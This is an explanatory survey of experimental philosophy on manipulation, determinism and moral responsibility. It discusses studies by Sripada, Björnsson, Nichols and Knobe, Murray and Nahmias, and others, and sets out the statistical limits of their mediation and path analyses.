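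The case against explanations that appeal to a manipulator is the weaker part of this argument, because the stories barely contain one. Katie's upbringing taught her to make decisions that almost always benefit her, but nobody who raised her meant her to kill. Philosophers who emphasise manipulators usually mean someone who intervenes to bring about a particular act. Latham and Tierney acknowledge that these philosophers would not expect a lower rating for Katie, but reply that such views are still incomplete because they leave out scope. That is fair, but the experiment doesn't show how people would judge a world in which neuroscientists had programmed everybody to kill on cue.

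The wording is also a problem. Participants in the universal stories read that upbringing, or the past and the laws, "play an important role in determining our actions", which can easily be taken to describe merely a strong influence. In the existential stories they read that these factors do not play an important role for people generally but causally determine Katie's behaviour, which makes her sound as if she has an unusual condition. The comprehension questions were meant to screen out misreadings. But the two versions required different answers about most people's actions, so the screening may have removed different kinds of reader from each, leaving groups that no longer differed by chance alone.

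Pereboom's challenge is to name a *principled* difference between adjacent cases, and it is not obvious why being manipulated alongside others should make anyone more blameworthy. If a drug in the water supply made one man violent, it would be strange to blame him more on learning that his whole town had drunk it. Latham and Tierney answer that they need not defend the difference. They have shown that determination by factors beyond Plum's control does not fully explain the reaction to his cases, which is enough for an objection to Pereboom's explanatory step. The objection is weaker against a transfer argument, which does not need that explanation.

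The interpretation of these results therefore depends on which set of ratings one regards as distorted. A compatibilist can say that readers are too lenient to the lone Katie because she seems abnormal. An incompatibilist can say that they are too harsh in the universal case, since excusing Katie there would mean excusing everybody, and people may resist that conclusion. The experiment is consistent with both explanations. The counterfactual account does not help to decide between them, because a gentler Katie would have spared Mr Plum whether or not her neighbours were in the same position, so the account gives no reason to expect the number of people affected to change the ratings.

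The philosopher Peter van Inwagen thought it absurd that we might be free even if Martians were manipulating all of us. Latham and Tierney take their results to show that this is less absurd than it sounds, because people still speak of free will where determination is the norm. But an ordinary upbringing is very different from manipulation by Martians, and most readers already believe that something like the universal story is true of them.

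### Does an excuse need a manipulator?

Philosophers have also pursued this question without surveys. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (De Marco 2023) divides most soft-line replies into two camps. Manipulator-focused views hold that one cannot explain why the agent lacks responsibility without mentioning the manipulator. Bypassing views hold that the agent acquired the relevant attitudes in a way that went around the agent's capacities to assess, endorse and revise them. Some experimenters use "bypassing" differently, for the belief that a determined agent's own thoughts have no effect on what the agent does.

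Philosophers test the two camps against cases of "machine induction", in which a natural force has the effect a manipulator would have. In a version by Xiaofei Liu, Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals that a machine emits at random. Nobody designed or controls the machine. The signals happen to give him his character, values and patterns of reasoning, and he comes to think much as an ordinary person does. He eventually plans and carries out White's murder. The usual verdict is that Plum is not responsible, which is a problem for manipulator-focused views because the story has no manipulator.

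Liu argued in 2022 that the usual verdict is mistaken, because this Plum does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world. A compatibilist should therefore hold him responsible. Liu thinks the case is worse for bypassing theorists. They must either excuse Plum, which would mean excusing everyone in a deterministic world and giving up compatibilism, or blame him, which would mean taking the hard line.

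De Marco replies that bypassing a person's capacities was never meant to be a sufficient excuse. Alfred Mele, whose view is Liu's main target, gives the example of Carl, who resolves not to eat snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator gives him an urge to eat one. Carl can always resist, but he gives in about one time in twenty. It is implausible that he escapes responsibility for eating those snacks just because the manipulator caused the urge. Mele excuses an agent only under much stricter conditions. The agent must have had, for years, a system of values that ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and must have been responsible for having those values. Some recent interference, to which the agent did not consent, must then have changed those values suddenly and radically. The change must leave the agent either unable to do otherwise in the relevant sense, or able to do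 so only because of the new values.

Whether Plum is blameworthy in the machine case then depends on the details of the story. If the signals suddenly turn a man who could not have wanted to kill White into one who does, Mele's conditions excuse him. They do not excuse ordinary people in a deterministic world, whose values seldom change like that, so De Marco thinks excusing Plum does not require excusing everyone else. If the suddenly transformed Plum does seem blameless, views that focus on the manipulator still cannot explain why. Björnsson's infection finding offers some evidence that ordinary people would excuse him too.

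Mele's conditions also fit survey participants' judgments about Sally and Plum. Sally lost good values that she had developed herself, and most readers excused her. The Plum of Case 2 never had other values to lose, so he has no excuse under Mele's conditions. Feltz's participants did not excuse him either, although their average rating for the corresponding story was barely above the midpoint (4.28 out of 7, according to Björnsson).

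## Do people excuse manipulated agents because the act is not truly their own?

If neuroscientists program Plum from the beginning of his life, he has no earlier values to lose, but readers may not picture him that way. Sripada doubts that many people see infants as blank slates. He suspects that when people read about someone manipulated from infancy, they imagine that the manipulator's values cover a deep self, the values and attitudes that make up who the person really is. That deep self may abhor killing, as most people do. On this explanation, readers excuse the manipulated agent because they think the act is not truly his own.

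If people excuse manipulated agents because their acts don't come from their deep selves, that would suit compatibilists, since a person in a deterministic world can still act from her deep self. Sripada adds another kind of damage, which he calls corrupted information. To make sure that a boy will one day kill a particular woman, a manipulator would probably have to tell him only bad things about her, hide how horrible killing is and keep him from seeing quarrels settled peacefully. A man raised like this cannot weigh his options properly. Incompatibilists such as Robert Kane and Pereboom think readers are reacting to the agent's lack of ultimate control, because the desires and values he acts on come from sources outside him. Everyone in a deterministic world would lack that control too.

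Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about which feature of a situation caused their reaction, so asking participants for their reasons would not establish why they excuse a manipulated agent. Sripada therefore had participants rate both how damaged the agent seemed and how free he was, and examined how the two ratings were related.

### Bill and Dr. Z

In Sripada's story, Bill sees Mrs. White jogging in the park. He hates her, thinks calmly about his own desires and values, and decides to kill her. Afterwards he wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. Participants then learn about Dr. Z, an expert in indoctrination who also hates Mrs. White. He plans to take a baby from an orphanage and raise him, scripting the major events of his life so that the child will do whatever it takes to kill her. Dr. Z has tried this on five other children, and all five grew up to kill the people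 he had chosen.

Sripada recruited 240 participants through Mechanical Turk. Half read that Dr. Z carried out the plan on Bill, who never found out. The other half read that another family adopted Bill at the last minute and that he came to hate Mrs. White purely by chance. The adult Bill has the same desire in both versions and reaches his decision in the same way.

Sripada worried that some readers had misunderstood how the manipulation worked, so he gave another 120 people the manipulation story with an extra paragraph. In that paragraph, Bill learns about right and wrong as he grows up, knows the truth about Mrs. White and is not acting on an irresistible impulse. He has hopes and dreams like anyone else, but his core values permit killing her.

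All participants rated nine statements. Three were about freedom and responsibility, three about corrupted information and three about whether the act conflicted with Bill's deep self. The table gives average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), which reverses Sripada's numbering.

| Statement, in short | Not manipulated | Manipulated | Manipulated, extra paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
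| He killed of his own free will | 6.40 | 3.91 | 4.97 |
| He was in control of whether he killed | 6.18 | 4.49 | 5.22 |
| He is morally responsible | 6.51 | 4.84 | 5.62 |
| He acted on false information about her | 2.40 | 5.20 | 3.67 |
| He does not truly know that it was wrong | 2.72 | 4.62 | 2.88 |
| He knew no non-violent ways of acting | 2.57 | 4.92 | 3.58 |
| The act does not reflect who he is deep down | 1.93 | 3.57 | 3.37 |
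| The real Bill did not want it; Dr. Z did | 1.52 | 4.28 | 3.72 |
| Dr. Z constrained him to act against his deep wishes | 1.68 | 4.23 | 3.93 |

The share of readers who agreed that Bill killed of his own free will was 91 per cent without manipulation, 36 per cent with it, and 66 per cent when the manipulation story included the extra paragraph. Cova later ran the extended story and the control in a single study and got nearly the same figures, 65 and 95 per cent. Manipulation lowered judgements of moral responsibility less than judgements of free will. Even without the extra paragraph, the manipulated Bill's average responsibility rating was above the neutral midpoint, so many readers who would not call his act free still held him responsible.

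The extra paragraph mainly changed what readers thought Bill knew. On average, 63 per cent of readers agreed with the statements about corrupted information without the paragraph, and 30 per cent agreed with it. Agreement with the three statements about the deep self fell only from 38 to 32 per cent, and only one of them showed a reliable change. Yet the share who called the killing free nearly doubled. Bill's improved knowledge therefore explains that rise better than a new view of who he was deep down, although Sripada recruited the groups for separate studies.

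### How mediation analysis works

These averages show that manipulation lowers ratings of freedom, but they don't show why. Sripada's answer depends on mediation analysis, which Phillips and Shaw also used in their famine studies.

In an invented example, readers of a control story rate an agent's free will at 6 on average, and readers of a manipulation story rate it at 4, so the total effect of manipulation is −2. Both groups also rate their agreement that the act was not truly the agent's own, averaging 2 in the control group and 5 in the manipulation group. This 3-point difference is *a*.

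The researcher then compares readers of the same story with one another. Suppose that each extra point of agreement that the act was not the agent's own goes with a free-will rating half a point lower. Call this *b*, so *b* is −0.5. Manipulation raises the middle rating by 3 points, and each of those points goes with a loss of half a point of free will, so the part of the drop that runs through the middle rating is 3 × −0.5, or −1.5. The remaining −0.5 is the direct effect:

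total effect = *a* × *b* + direct effect

−2 = (3 × −0.5) + (−0.5)

In this example, the belief that the act was not truly the agent's own accounts for three quarters of the drop. Researchers call the mediation full when the direct effect is close to zero and partial when a substantial direct effect remains. The name "direct" is slightly misleading, because this effect includes every route from the story to the free-will rating that the researcher did not measure.

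Sripada reasoned that, because he had not asked readers about ultimate control, any response to it should have shown up as a direct effect. When he tested the six statements about damage one at a time, five each accounted for a reliable part of the drop in free-will ratings, between 17 and 45 per cent. The statement that the real Bill did not truly want to kill Mrs. White accounted for the most, about 1.1 points of the 2.5-point drop.

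He then combined the answers to all nine statements in a structural equation model, which estimates the attitude behind each group of answers and how strongly these attitudes are connected. Corrupted information and deep-self discordance together accounted for 82 per cent of the effect of manipulation, and the direct effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When he compared the story with the extra paragraph to the control, the three deep-self statements accounted for 90 per cent of the remaining difference in free-will ratings. Sripada concluded that people respond to the damage compatibilists describe, and that manipulation cases might even count in favour of compatibilism.

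An incompatibilist could answer that untrained readers who thought Bill was damaged imagined the case wrongly. Sripada replies that many of his participants did not think so, and those participants tended to call Bill free. He also thinks incompatibilists cannot simply stop relying on intuitions, because they would then need some general argument that determined agents are unfree. Such an argument would apply equally to people nobody has manipulated, so the manipulation story would add nothing to it.

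### What the calculation leaves open

When a researcher assigns stories at random, the total effect and *a* are effects of the story. But *b* is only an association between readers' views of Bill's deep self and their views of his freedom, because readers report both in the same questionnaire and are not assigned a view of his deep self. Thinking that Bill acted against his deep self may lead readers to call him unfree. But readers who have already decided that Bill is not to blame may also be inclined to say that he is not a killer deep down. Generally lenient readers may give the kinder answer to both questions without either answer influencing the other.

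The covariances that Sripada published also allow the calculation to be reversed, with the free-will rating as the middle variable. On this model, about 34 per cent of the effect of manipulation on the "real Bill" statement runs through the free-will rating, compared with 45 per cent in the order he assumed. The larger figure does not favour his order. *That’s a Lot to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models* warns that neither reversing the arrows nor comparing how well models fit can identify the right direction. With only three variables, all connected to one another, the model fits the data equally well whichever way the arrow between the middle variable and the outcome points. Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*, treat such models as members of one class and show how this complicates causal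 interpretation. To settle the direction, CBU statistics Wiki's *Reciprocal Links in a path model* suggests using psychological theory, or evidence that the supposed middle step happens before the outcome. Sripada's participants answered the questions in random order, so the timing of their answers doesn't help.

Measurement error can create the opposite problem for someone who rejects his explanation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the belief about the deep self explains the whole drop, with an *a* of 4 and a *b* of −0.5. The total effect is then −2 and the direct effect is zero. Now suppose the questions measure this belief so poorly that half of the variation in answers among readers of the same story is random noise. The difference between the groups stays at 4, but the observed connection with free will weakens to −0.25. The calculation now gives an effect of only −1 through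 the deep self and a false direct effect of −1. Such noise is likely here, since *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* includes survey measures of attitudes and beliefs among the variables that researchers measure imprecisely.

Badly worded questions can also exaggerate mediation. If agreeing with a statement about the middle variable already commits participants to a view about the outcome, the two ratings will rise and fall together because of the wording. Rose, Livengood and colleagues had already criticized Sripada's use of structural equation models in *Deep Trouble for the Deep Self* (2011), as part of a challenge to his related account of when people call an act intentional.

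### Björnsson's reworded questions

Björnsson thinks the wording of two deep-self statements undermines Sripada's result. In one, the real Bill "did not truly want to kill Mrs. White" and killed her only because Dr. Z wanted him to. In the other, Dr. Z constrains Bill to act against his deep wishes. Readers may agree with these statements only because they think Dr. Z determined what Bill did. In that case, Sripada was partly measuring the incompatibilist's explanation and counting it as the compatibilist's. These two statements also accounted for more of the effect than the third, which does not mention Dr. Z.

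Björnsson gave the same story and control condition to 361 people but removed Dr. Z from both statements. He replaced the statement about control with one saying that Bill deserves to be punished, because in one ordinary sense even a thermostat controls something. He also added a statement to capture the incompatibilist's worry: "Bill's killing of Mrs. White was ultimately explained by factors outside his control." He kept the 301 participants who correctly answered whether Dr. Z implemented his plan and whether Bill thought clearly about his desires and values.

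Manipulation lowered the average rating for free will, responsibility and deserved punishment from 6.6 to 5.1. The share who strongly agreed with all three statements fell from 51 to 7 per cent. Agreement that factors outside Bill's control ultimately explained the killing rose from 2.1 to 4.9. When Björnsson repeated Sripada's mediation analysis, corrupted information and deep self discordance no longer accounted for the whole drop. Manipulation also had a direct effect, which made up 43 per cent of the total effect (uncertainty range 30 to 56 per cent).

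The question about clear thinking may have influenced this result. It reminded readers that Bill was not confused, and Björnsson excluded those who answered no, who were probably among the most likely to think Bill damaged. However, Björnsson reports that including their answers did not meaningfully change the results.

Cova defends the deep self explanation by appealing to measurement error. In his simulations, imprecise measures left a direct effect even when beliefs about the deep self entirely determined responsibility ratings. He expects imprecision because phrases such as "deep down" are metaphors and people may not have full access to how they picture a case. The reliability of Björnsson's scales, estimated from how consistently people answered related statements, was 0.83 for corrupted information and 0.84 for the deep self. We can partly test Cova's defence by applying the standard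 correction for that much noise to Björnsson's published correlations. This reduces the direct effect from 43 per cent to a little under a third, so random noise alone does not remove it. The correction would miss an error common to all the statements, such as readers consistently taking "deep down" to mean something other than what the researchers intended.

Cova puts more weight on whether the deep self explanation makes correct new predictions. He tests this by comparing manipulated agents who do good with those who do harm.

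### Which judgment comes first?

Björnsson also asked whether judgments about the deep self produce judgments of freedom or result from them. He compared many causal models of the answers, using a score that improves with closer fit to the data and fewer connections. Models that matched Sripada's account, in which beliefs about the deep self influence judgments of freedom and never the reverse, scored clearly worse than the best models without that restriction. If one starts out neutral between the two kinds, the odds against Sripada's are roughly 100 to 1. In the best models, people first judge how free Bill was and whether the killing was under his control, and these judgments influence what they say about who he really is. People who seem to be describing an agent's inner psychology may therefore partly be describing where that psychology came from.

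The comparison is more informative than reversing one arrow among three variables. With ten ratings, different causal orders can imply different patterns of correlation, and some patterns fit the data badly. But Björnsson's models include only the story and the measured ratings. If some readers are more lenient than others across all the questions, the models omit that tendency, and the search may represent it as an influence of one answer on another. *That's a Lot to Process!* recommends using such tests more modestly, to find where a model goes wrong. Used that way, the tests give Björnsson good evidence against Sripada's model and weaker evidence for his own.

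Björnsson's reanalysis of Sripada's original data also gave mixed results. The best model in which the deep-self answers come before the judgments of freedom was considerably better than the best model with the opposite order, as Sripada would expect. But models with a direct effect of manipulation were much better than models without one, contrary to Sripada's main claim. Björnsson distrusts the first result because of the wording of the two statements. In a similar dispute over determined agents, David Rose and Shaun Nichols reversed the causal order that earlier researchers had assumed.

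It is also unclear what the new statement about ultimate explanation measured. Readers may call Bill unfree because outside factors explain the killing, or they may agree that outside factors explain it because they have already decided he was unfree. In Björnsson's models, between 49 and 78 per cent of the effect of manipulation on responsibility ratings ran through this statement, which looks like strong support for incompatibilists. In his best model, however, ratings of free will influence agreement with the statement, so agreement with it cannot be why readers denied that Bill acted freely. A model with that influence reversed is almost as good, so the data do not settle which explanation is right.

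### Was the intuition a compatibilist one?

In *What Makes an Intuition a Compatibilist Intuition?*, Gorin (2013) raises a different objection to Sripada that would stand even if the statistics were flawless. He argues that Bill's story differs in relevant ways from the cases incompatibilists have developed, and that Sripada failed to build determinism into it. The data therefore cannot settle the dispute between compatibilists and incompatibilists.

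Incompatibilists can agree that false information and inner conflict excuse people. They also require ultimate control, which they think even an undamaged agent would lack in a deterministic world. Both sides can therefore accept Sripada's finding that readers excuse Bill when they think he is damaged. To support compatibilism, Sripada would need to show that readers hold an agent responsible when they regard that agent as both undamaged and fully determined. Pereboom describes Plum as meeting the conditions compatibilists have proposed, whereas many of Sripada's readers thought Bill did not know that killing was wrong.

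The extra paragraph about Bill's education partly answers this objection. It describes Bill as knowing right from wrong and acting on his own values, and most readers called his act free. Björnsson adds that even in the original story, Bill reflects on his values and endorses the killing. If readers still see a conflict with his deep self, they might see one in Plum too.

Björnsson also partly defends Sripada's use of a case without determinism. Dr. Z is an expert who has succeeded five times out of five, so readers have good reason to think Bill was almost certain to kill. Anyone who excuses people when outside factors determine their actions should also be inclined, though somewhat less, to excuse them when those factors make their actions very likely. Mele's version of the Plum case, which includes a tiny chance of failure, suggests the same.

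Björnsson's own data weaken this defence. Participants who read that Dr. Z had raised Bill agreed only moderately that factors outside his control ultimately explained the killing, so many of them probably did not see it as fully determined. In Feltz's explicitly deterministic stories, average free will ratings were below Björnsson's 5.1 for both the agent programmed early in life and the one shaped by his culture (4.91). The gap is consistent with determinism having some effect of its own, but the stories and questions also differ in other ways. Gorin's objection therefore limits what Sripada's results can show about determinism, though the results are still evidence about manipulation.

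### Damage or lack of ultimate control?

The claim that holds up best is that people are less inclined to excuse a manipulated agent who knows what he is doing. In both Sripada's and Cova's experiments, most readers called Bill's act free when they learned from an extra paragraph that he understood morality and knew the truth about his victim. This result does not depend on any assumption about which judgment came first. It supports the corrupted-information part of Sripada's explanation more than the deep-self part, because the extra paragraph hardly changed what readers thought about Bill's deep self.

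Perceived damage does not account for the whole effect of manipulation. Even when readers were told explicitly what Bill knew and valued, about a third declined to call his act free, compared with fewer than one in ten when nobody had manipulated him. The direct effect Björnsson found also remains after a correction for random noise. Björnsson offers another explanation for the effect of the extra paragraph, suggesting that many people have both compatibilist and incompatibilist tendencies and that stressing Bill's normality strengthens the compatibilist ones. *Conflicting Intuitions* (2026) gives this idea some general support, arguing from experimental research that a single person often feels pulled in opposite directions by the same thought experiment.

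Lack of ultimate control does not necessarily account for the rest. Björnsson notes that the most obvious factor outside Bill's control is Dr. Z. A reader who excuses Bill because somebody planned the killing would therefore agree with the new statement as readily as an incompatibilist would. Björnsson acknowledges that compatibilists may also hold that responsibility requires a suitably normal history. Neither he nor Sripada asked readers about these possibilities. The famine studies suggest that a planner can affect judgments without harming the agent psychologically.

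Katie's case gives a further reason for doubt. If ordinary people thought freedom required ultimate control over one's values, far fewer should have called her act free in the version where upbringing determined everyone's actions. An incompatibilist can reply that the story was worded too loosely for readers to take the determination literally.

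## Do people think a determined agent's own thoughts make no difference?

Incompatibilists can explain away the judgments of readers who blamed Katie by saying that those readers took "determined" too loosely. Compatibilists can similarly argue that people who say nobody in a deterministic world could be responsible may be imagining a world where what anyone believes, wants or decides makes no difference. Compatibilists agree that nobody would be responsible in such a world, so these answers would not be evidence for incompatibilism. Philosophers began to suspect this confusion after early surveys gave seemingly contradictory results.

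### Surveys that point both ways

Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Surveying Freedom*, asked undergraduates who had not studied free will to imagine a supercomputer with complete information about the laws of nature and the state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it predicts that he will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. Almost all participants thought this impossible, so the researchers asked them to judge Jeremy as if it were true. In one group, 76 per cent said that he robbed the bank of his own free will, and in another, 83 per cent said that he was blameworthy. Anger at the crime can't explain this, because 68 per cent thought he acted freely in a version where he saved a child from a burning building, and 79 per cent in one where he went jogging.

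Readers might have noticed only that a computer predicted Jeremy's behaviour, and not that anything made it inevitable. The researchers therefore wrote another story, in which genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. Different families adopt the identical twins Fred and Barney. Fred grows up to value money above all else, and Barney to value honesty. Each finds a wallet containing $1,000, which Fred keeps and Barney returns. Of the participants, 76 per cent said that both acted of their own free will. In 2006 the team described a universe that starts again and again from the same conditions and laws, so that people make the same decisions every time. *Do People Understand Determinism?*, by Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer, reports that 77 per cent of participants in that study attributed responsibility and 66 per cent attributed free will.

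In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) got a very different answer by asking a more general question. Undergraduates at the University of Utah read about two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries for lunch. Given the past, he had to decide as he did. Universe B is the same except that the past does not completely cause human decisions. More than 90 per cent thought our own universe was more like B.

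Some participants then read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Most of them said Bill was fully morally responsible. Others read no story and answered only whether a person in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and most said no.

| What participants judged | Responsible or blameworthy | Acted of own free will |
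|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank, as the computer predicted | 83% | 76% |
| Fred keeps the wallet | 60% | 76% |
| Agent in the re-created universe | 77% | 66% |
| Bill burns down his house in Universe A | 72% | not asked |
| Bill stabs his family in Universe A (short version) | 50% | not asked |
| Anyone at all in Universe A | 14% | not asked |

Nichols and Knobe suggested that people hold an incompatibilist theory of responsibility, which the abstract question brings out. A vividly described murder, they suggested, provokes an emotional reaction that overrides this theory. On this view, the compatibilist answers are mistakes. But most participants also thought that Jeremy went jogging freely, and jogging provokes no outrage. *Why compatibilist intuitions are not mistaken* (Andow and Cova 2015) also cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies, which found that any effect of emotion is far too small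 to explain the gap between answers to the abstract and concrete questions.

The stories also describe determinism differently. The Universe A story stresses that each decision *had to happen*, whereas the supercomputer story stresses prediction. Björnsson notes in *Incompatibilism and “Bypassed” Agency* that people attribute less responsibility when a description stresses necessity. This may be because such descriptions convey determinism more clearly, or because they suggest something worse than determinism.

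### Two meanings of bypassing

Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray argued that people confuse determinism with what they call bypassing, in which an agent ends up doing something regardless of what the agent thought, wanted or tried to do. Andow and Cova give the example of someone acting under a hypnotic suggestion. Determinism doesn't imply bypassing. If the past caused John to want French fries and the want caused him to order them, his want made a difference, since without it he would have ordered something else.

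The bypassing views that De Marco discusses are instead about manipulation that goes around a person's capacities to assess and revise her own values. Plum in Case 2 is bypassed in this sense, because the neuroscientists programmed his selfish reasoning before he could assess anything, but not in Nahmias and Murray's sense, because his reasoning does lead him to kill. The hijackers' compliance drug bypasses Bill in Nahmias and Murray's sense, since his hand fires the pistol whatever he wants. The pill in Murray and Lombrozo's coffee story works more like Plum's programming, since the businessman acts on a desire that he never had a chance to assess.

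The surveys on determinism don't bear directly on soft-line replies, though confusing the two senses would make it seem that they do. Readers who think that determinism makes everyone's thoughts make no difference misunderstand determinism. A philosopher who says that manipulators go around Plum's capacities is instead making a claim about how Plum came to have his values.

### The evidence for a confusion

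An early hint came from a 2007 study by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran. Participants were quite willing to hold people responsible when the story described the causes of their actions in psychological terms, but less willing when it described them in neurological terms. Readers of the neurological version could easily have concluded that brain processes rather than thoughts caused the actions.

Murray and Nahmias tested the idea more directly in a 2014 paper. They randomly assigned participants to one of four versions. Two were Nichols and Knobe's abstract question and their story of Bill. The other two used the re-created universe, one with an abstract description and one with a story about a woman called Jill who steals a necklace. Participants rated seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three were about responsibility: that a person in that universe can be fully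 morally responsible, can have free will, and deserves blame for doing bad things. The other four were about bypassing: that a person's decisions, wants and beliefs each have "no effect" on what the person ends up being caused to do, and that the person has no control over it.

People who agreed more with the bypassing statements attributed much less responsibility, with a correlation of −0.73. Participants were more likely to agree with them after the abstract version of Universe A than after the story of Bill, which makes it clear that he kills because of what he wants. When Murray and Nahmias compared the two abstract descriptions, they found in a mediation analysis that the difference in bypassing ratings accounted for most of the difference in responsibility ratings.

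In a further study they tried to prevent the confusion by adding a passage saying that people's beliefs, desires and decisions *are* part of the causal chains that lead to their actions, though earlier events always cause them. Responsibility ratings rose modestly. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed what participants read about bypassing. But for Universe A, agreement with bypassing fell only from 66 to 49 per cent, so almost half the participants still affirmed what the story had just denied. Either the confusion is very hard to correct or those participants meant something else by their answers.

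### The same correlation with the arrow reversed

Mediation analysis assumes a causal order and cannot establish it. Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, pointed out that Murray and Nahmias's data fit two different orders:

Murray and Nahmias: reading about determinism → believing that thoughts and wishes have no effect → denying responsibility

Rose and Nichols: reading about determinism → denying responsibility → agreeing that thoughts and wishes have no effect

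Both diagrams connect the bypassing answers to the responsibility answers, and the correlation of −0.73 is the same in either direction, so it doesn't favor either diagram. The diagrams differ in what else they predict. If Murray and Nahmias are right, then among readers who gave the same bypassing answers, the description they read should make no further difference to responsibility. If Rose and Nichols are right, then among readers who gave the same responsibility answers, the description should make no further difference to bypassing. But when two sets of answers are this closely correlated, holding one fixed nearly fixes the other, so both predictions can look roughly true in the same data. Murray and Nahmias later found this when they ran the reversed analysis, and they told Rose and Nichols that it worked as well.

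Rose and Nichols therefore ran a new study that could separate the predictions better. Sixty participants read about both universes, and each then rated the seven statements about either Universe A or Universe B. Rose and Nichols's own diagram fitted the answers well, but Murray and Nahmias's fitted them poorly. If Murray and Nahmias's diagram were correct, a mismatch that large would occur only about once in 800 samples. When Rose and Nichols separated the questions about free will and responsibility, in the best model determinism lowered ratings of free will, and those lower ratings in turn lowered ratings of responsibility and raised agreement with bypassing.

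Sixty people is a small sample, but Björnsson got the same result with 109. In his data, 77 per cent of the effect of determinism on responsibility did not run through the bypassing answers, whereas almost none of its effect on bypassing remained after he adjusted for responsibility. This is strong evidence against the claim that people deny responsibility *only* because they believe in bypassing. It is weaker evidence about whether beliefs about bypassing affect judgments of responsibility or the reverse, because both diagrams leave out any direct arrow from the story to the last variable. Murray and Nahmias's diagram fits the data perfectly again if one is added. The two studies also compared determinism with indeterminism, whereas Murray and Nahmias had compared two descriptions of determinism, so bypassing could still partly explain why one description elicits less blame than another.

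### Why not volcanoes or computers?

Something about human decisions in particular seems to produce the bypassing answers. People don't make the same mistake about other things in a deterministic universe, as they would if they simply misunderstood determinism. When Oisín Deery and colleagues explained determinism to participants, most still said that whether a volcano erupts depends on the physical processes before it. Joshua Knobe found that people tended to disagree that the programs and data of computers in such a universe have no effect on what the computers do. They also tended to disagree that emotions have no effect on facial expressions.

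Rose and Nichols suspected that many people think of decisions as undetermined by definition. They compare decisions to random processes. If determinism is true, it seems right to say that random processes have no effect on what people do, because there are none. Likewise, someone who thinks that nobody really decides anything in Universe A might agree that decisions have no effect there.

To test this, they gave each participant one of three stories set in a deterministic universe, in which John decides to have French fries, John adds 39 and 6 in his head, or an earthquake knocks over a tree. Participants rated a bypassing statement matched to their story on a scale from 1 to 7, and then said whether such events happen in that universe. The researchers analysed the answers of the 95 participants, out of 158, who passed two comprehension questions.

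| Story | Agreement that the cause has no effect | "Yes, this happens in that universe" |
|---|---|---|
| People make decisions | 4.75 | 53% |
| People add numbers | 3.50 | 88% |
| Trees fall over | 2.00 | 100% |

Nearly half the participants denied that people in a deterministic universe make decisions, although the story had just said that John made one. These participants were more likely to agree with the bypassing statement. A follow-up used two more closely matched stories. In one, John orders French fries from a menu. In the other, Mark looks at the prices and tells a friend the total for fries and a soda. Participants were less sure that John had made a decision than that Mark had added the prices (4.07 and 4.69 out of 6).

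If this explanation is right, bypassing answers are an awkward way of expressing incompatibilism. Rose and Nichols conclude that the incompatibilism goes deeper than philosophers had thought, because it concerns choice itself, not just free choice. But the explanation suits statements about decisions better than statements about beliefs and wants, since few people would say that determinism abolishes wanting. Björnsson found that the statements about beliefs and wants correlated even more strongly with responsibility than the one about decisions. He also asked participants directly whether people in their universe believe things and make decisions based on those beliefs. Models in which determinism affects the bypassing answers only by making participants doubt that they do did not fit his data at all.

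### Thoughts that pass the cause along

Björnsson's own explanation is that participants understand determinism well enough but take "no effect" to mean "no *independent* effect". If somebody pushes the first in a row of dominoes, one could naturally say that the fifth made no difference, since it only passed on the push, or that it did, since it knocked over the sixth. Someone who gives the first answer still understands how dominoes work. Likewise, people may agree that John's wants have no effect, meaning only that they add nothing that earlier events had not already settled.

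Björnsson tested this with a "throughpass" statement, which says that when earlier events lead someone to act, they usually do so through that person's beliefs and wants. Anyone who thinks that determinism makes beliefs and wants irrelevant to action should reject this statement, so agreement with throughpass should fall sharply as agreement with bypassing rises. Björnsson also removed the statement about control, because compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about what control is, and changed "end up being caused to do" to "do". The correlation between bypassing and responsibility remained strong, at −0.63.

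Of the 155 participants whose answers he analysed, 122 agreed at least slightly with throughpass. Those who agreed more with throughpass also tended to agree slightly more with bypassing (a correlation of 0.25), and throughpass had no clear relation to responsibility. In the experiment with 109 people, throughpass and bypassing were unrelated. Many participants said both that wants and beliefs cause actions and that they have no effect on them. These answers are consistent if "no effect" means no independent effect.

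A defender of the bypassing hypothesis can question what the throughpass statement measures. The statement begins by supposing that earlier events cause the action, and participants may agree with it mainly because this is true in the story, without thinking much about the role of beliefs. Some people also tend to agree with any survey statement, which pushes any two statements towards a positive correlation. This tendency could hide a modest negative relation between throughpass and bypassing. It is less likely to hide a strong one, since it did not hide the strong negative relation between bypassing and responsibility.

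Björnsson thinks people hold an agent responsible when they see the agent's motives as an important part of the explanation of what happened. Abstract descriptions of determinism make motives look like mere links in a causal chain, whereas a story like Bill's draws attention back to them. This would explain why adding a passage about beliefs and desires raised responsibility ratings only a little. It also predicts that people who already think earlier events determine human decisions will find Universe A less striking and excuse fewer people in it. His data fit this prediction, but few participants held that view (14 of 155 in the first experiment). Björnsson believes incompatibilism probably rests on a mistake, though a subtler one than thinking that thoughts make no difference.

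### Free will no matter what

Researchers have raised similar doubts about the compatibilist answers. Adam Feltz and Melissa Millan argued that many people who call determined agents free would call anyone free, whatever the circumstances. They tested this with fatalism, which they define as the view that what happens had to happen regardless of what came before. Determinism is only the view that it had to happen *given* what came before.

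In Feltz and Millan's story, a special book contains every decision that anyone will ever make. Once the book includes John's decision to kill his wife, he cannot avoid killing her, regardless of his thoughts, beliefs, desires and plans. Participants attributed less free will and responsibility to John than to an agent in a deterministic universe. But a substantial number still thought John free and responsible, and people's ratings of one agent predicted their ratings of the other. Feltz and Millan concluded that many apparent compatibilists are not responding to the things compatibilists care about, such as whether agents control what they do.

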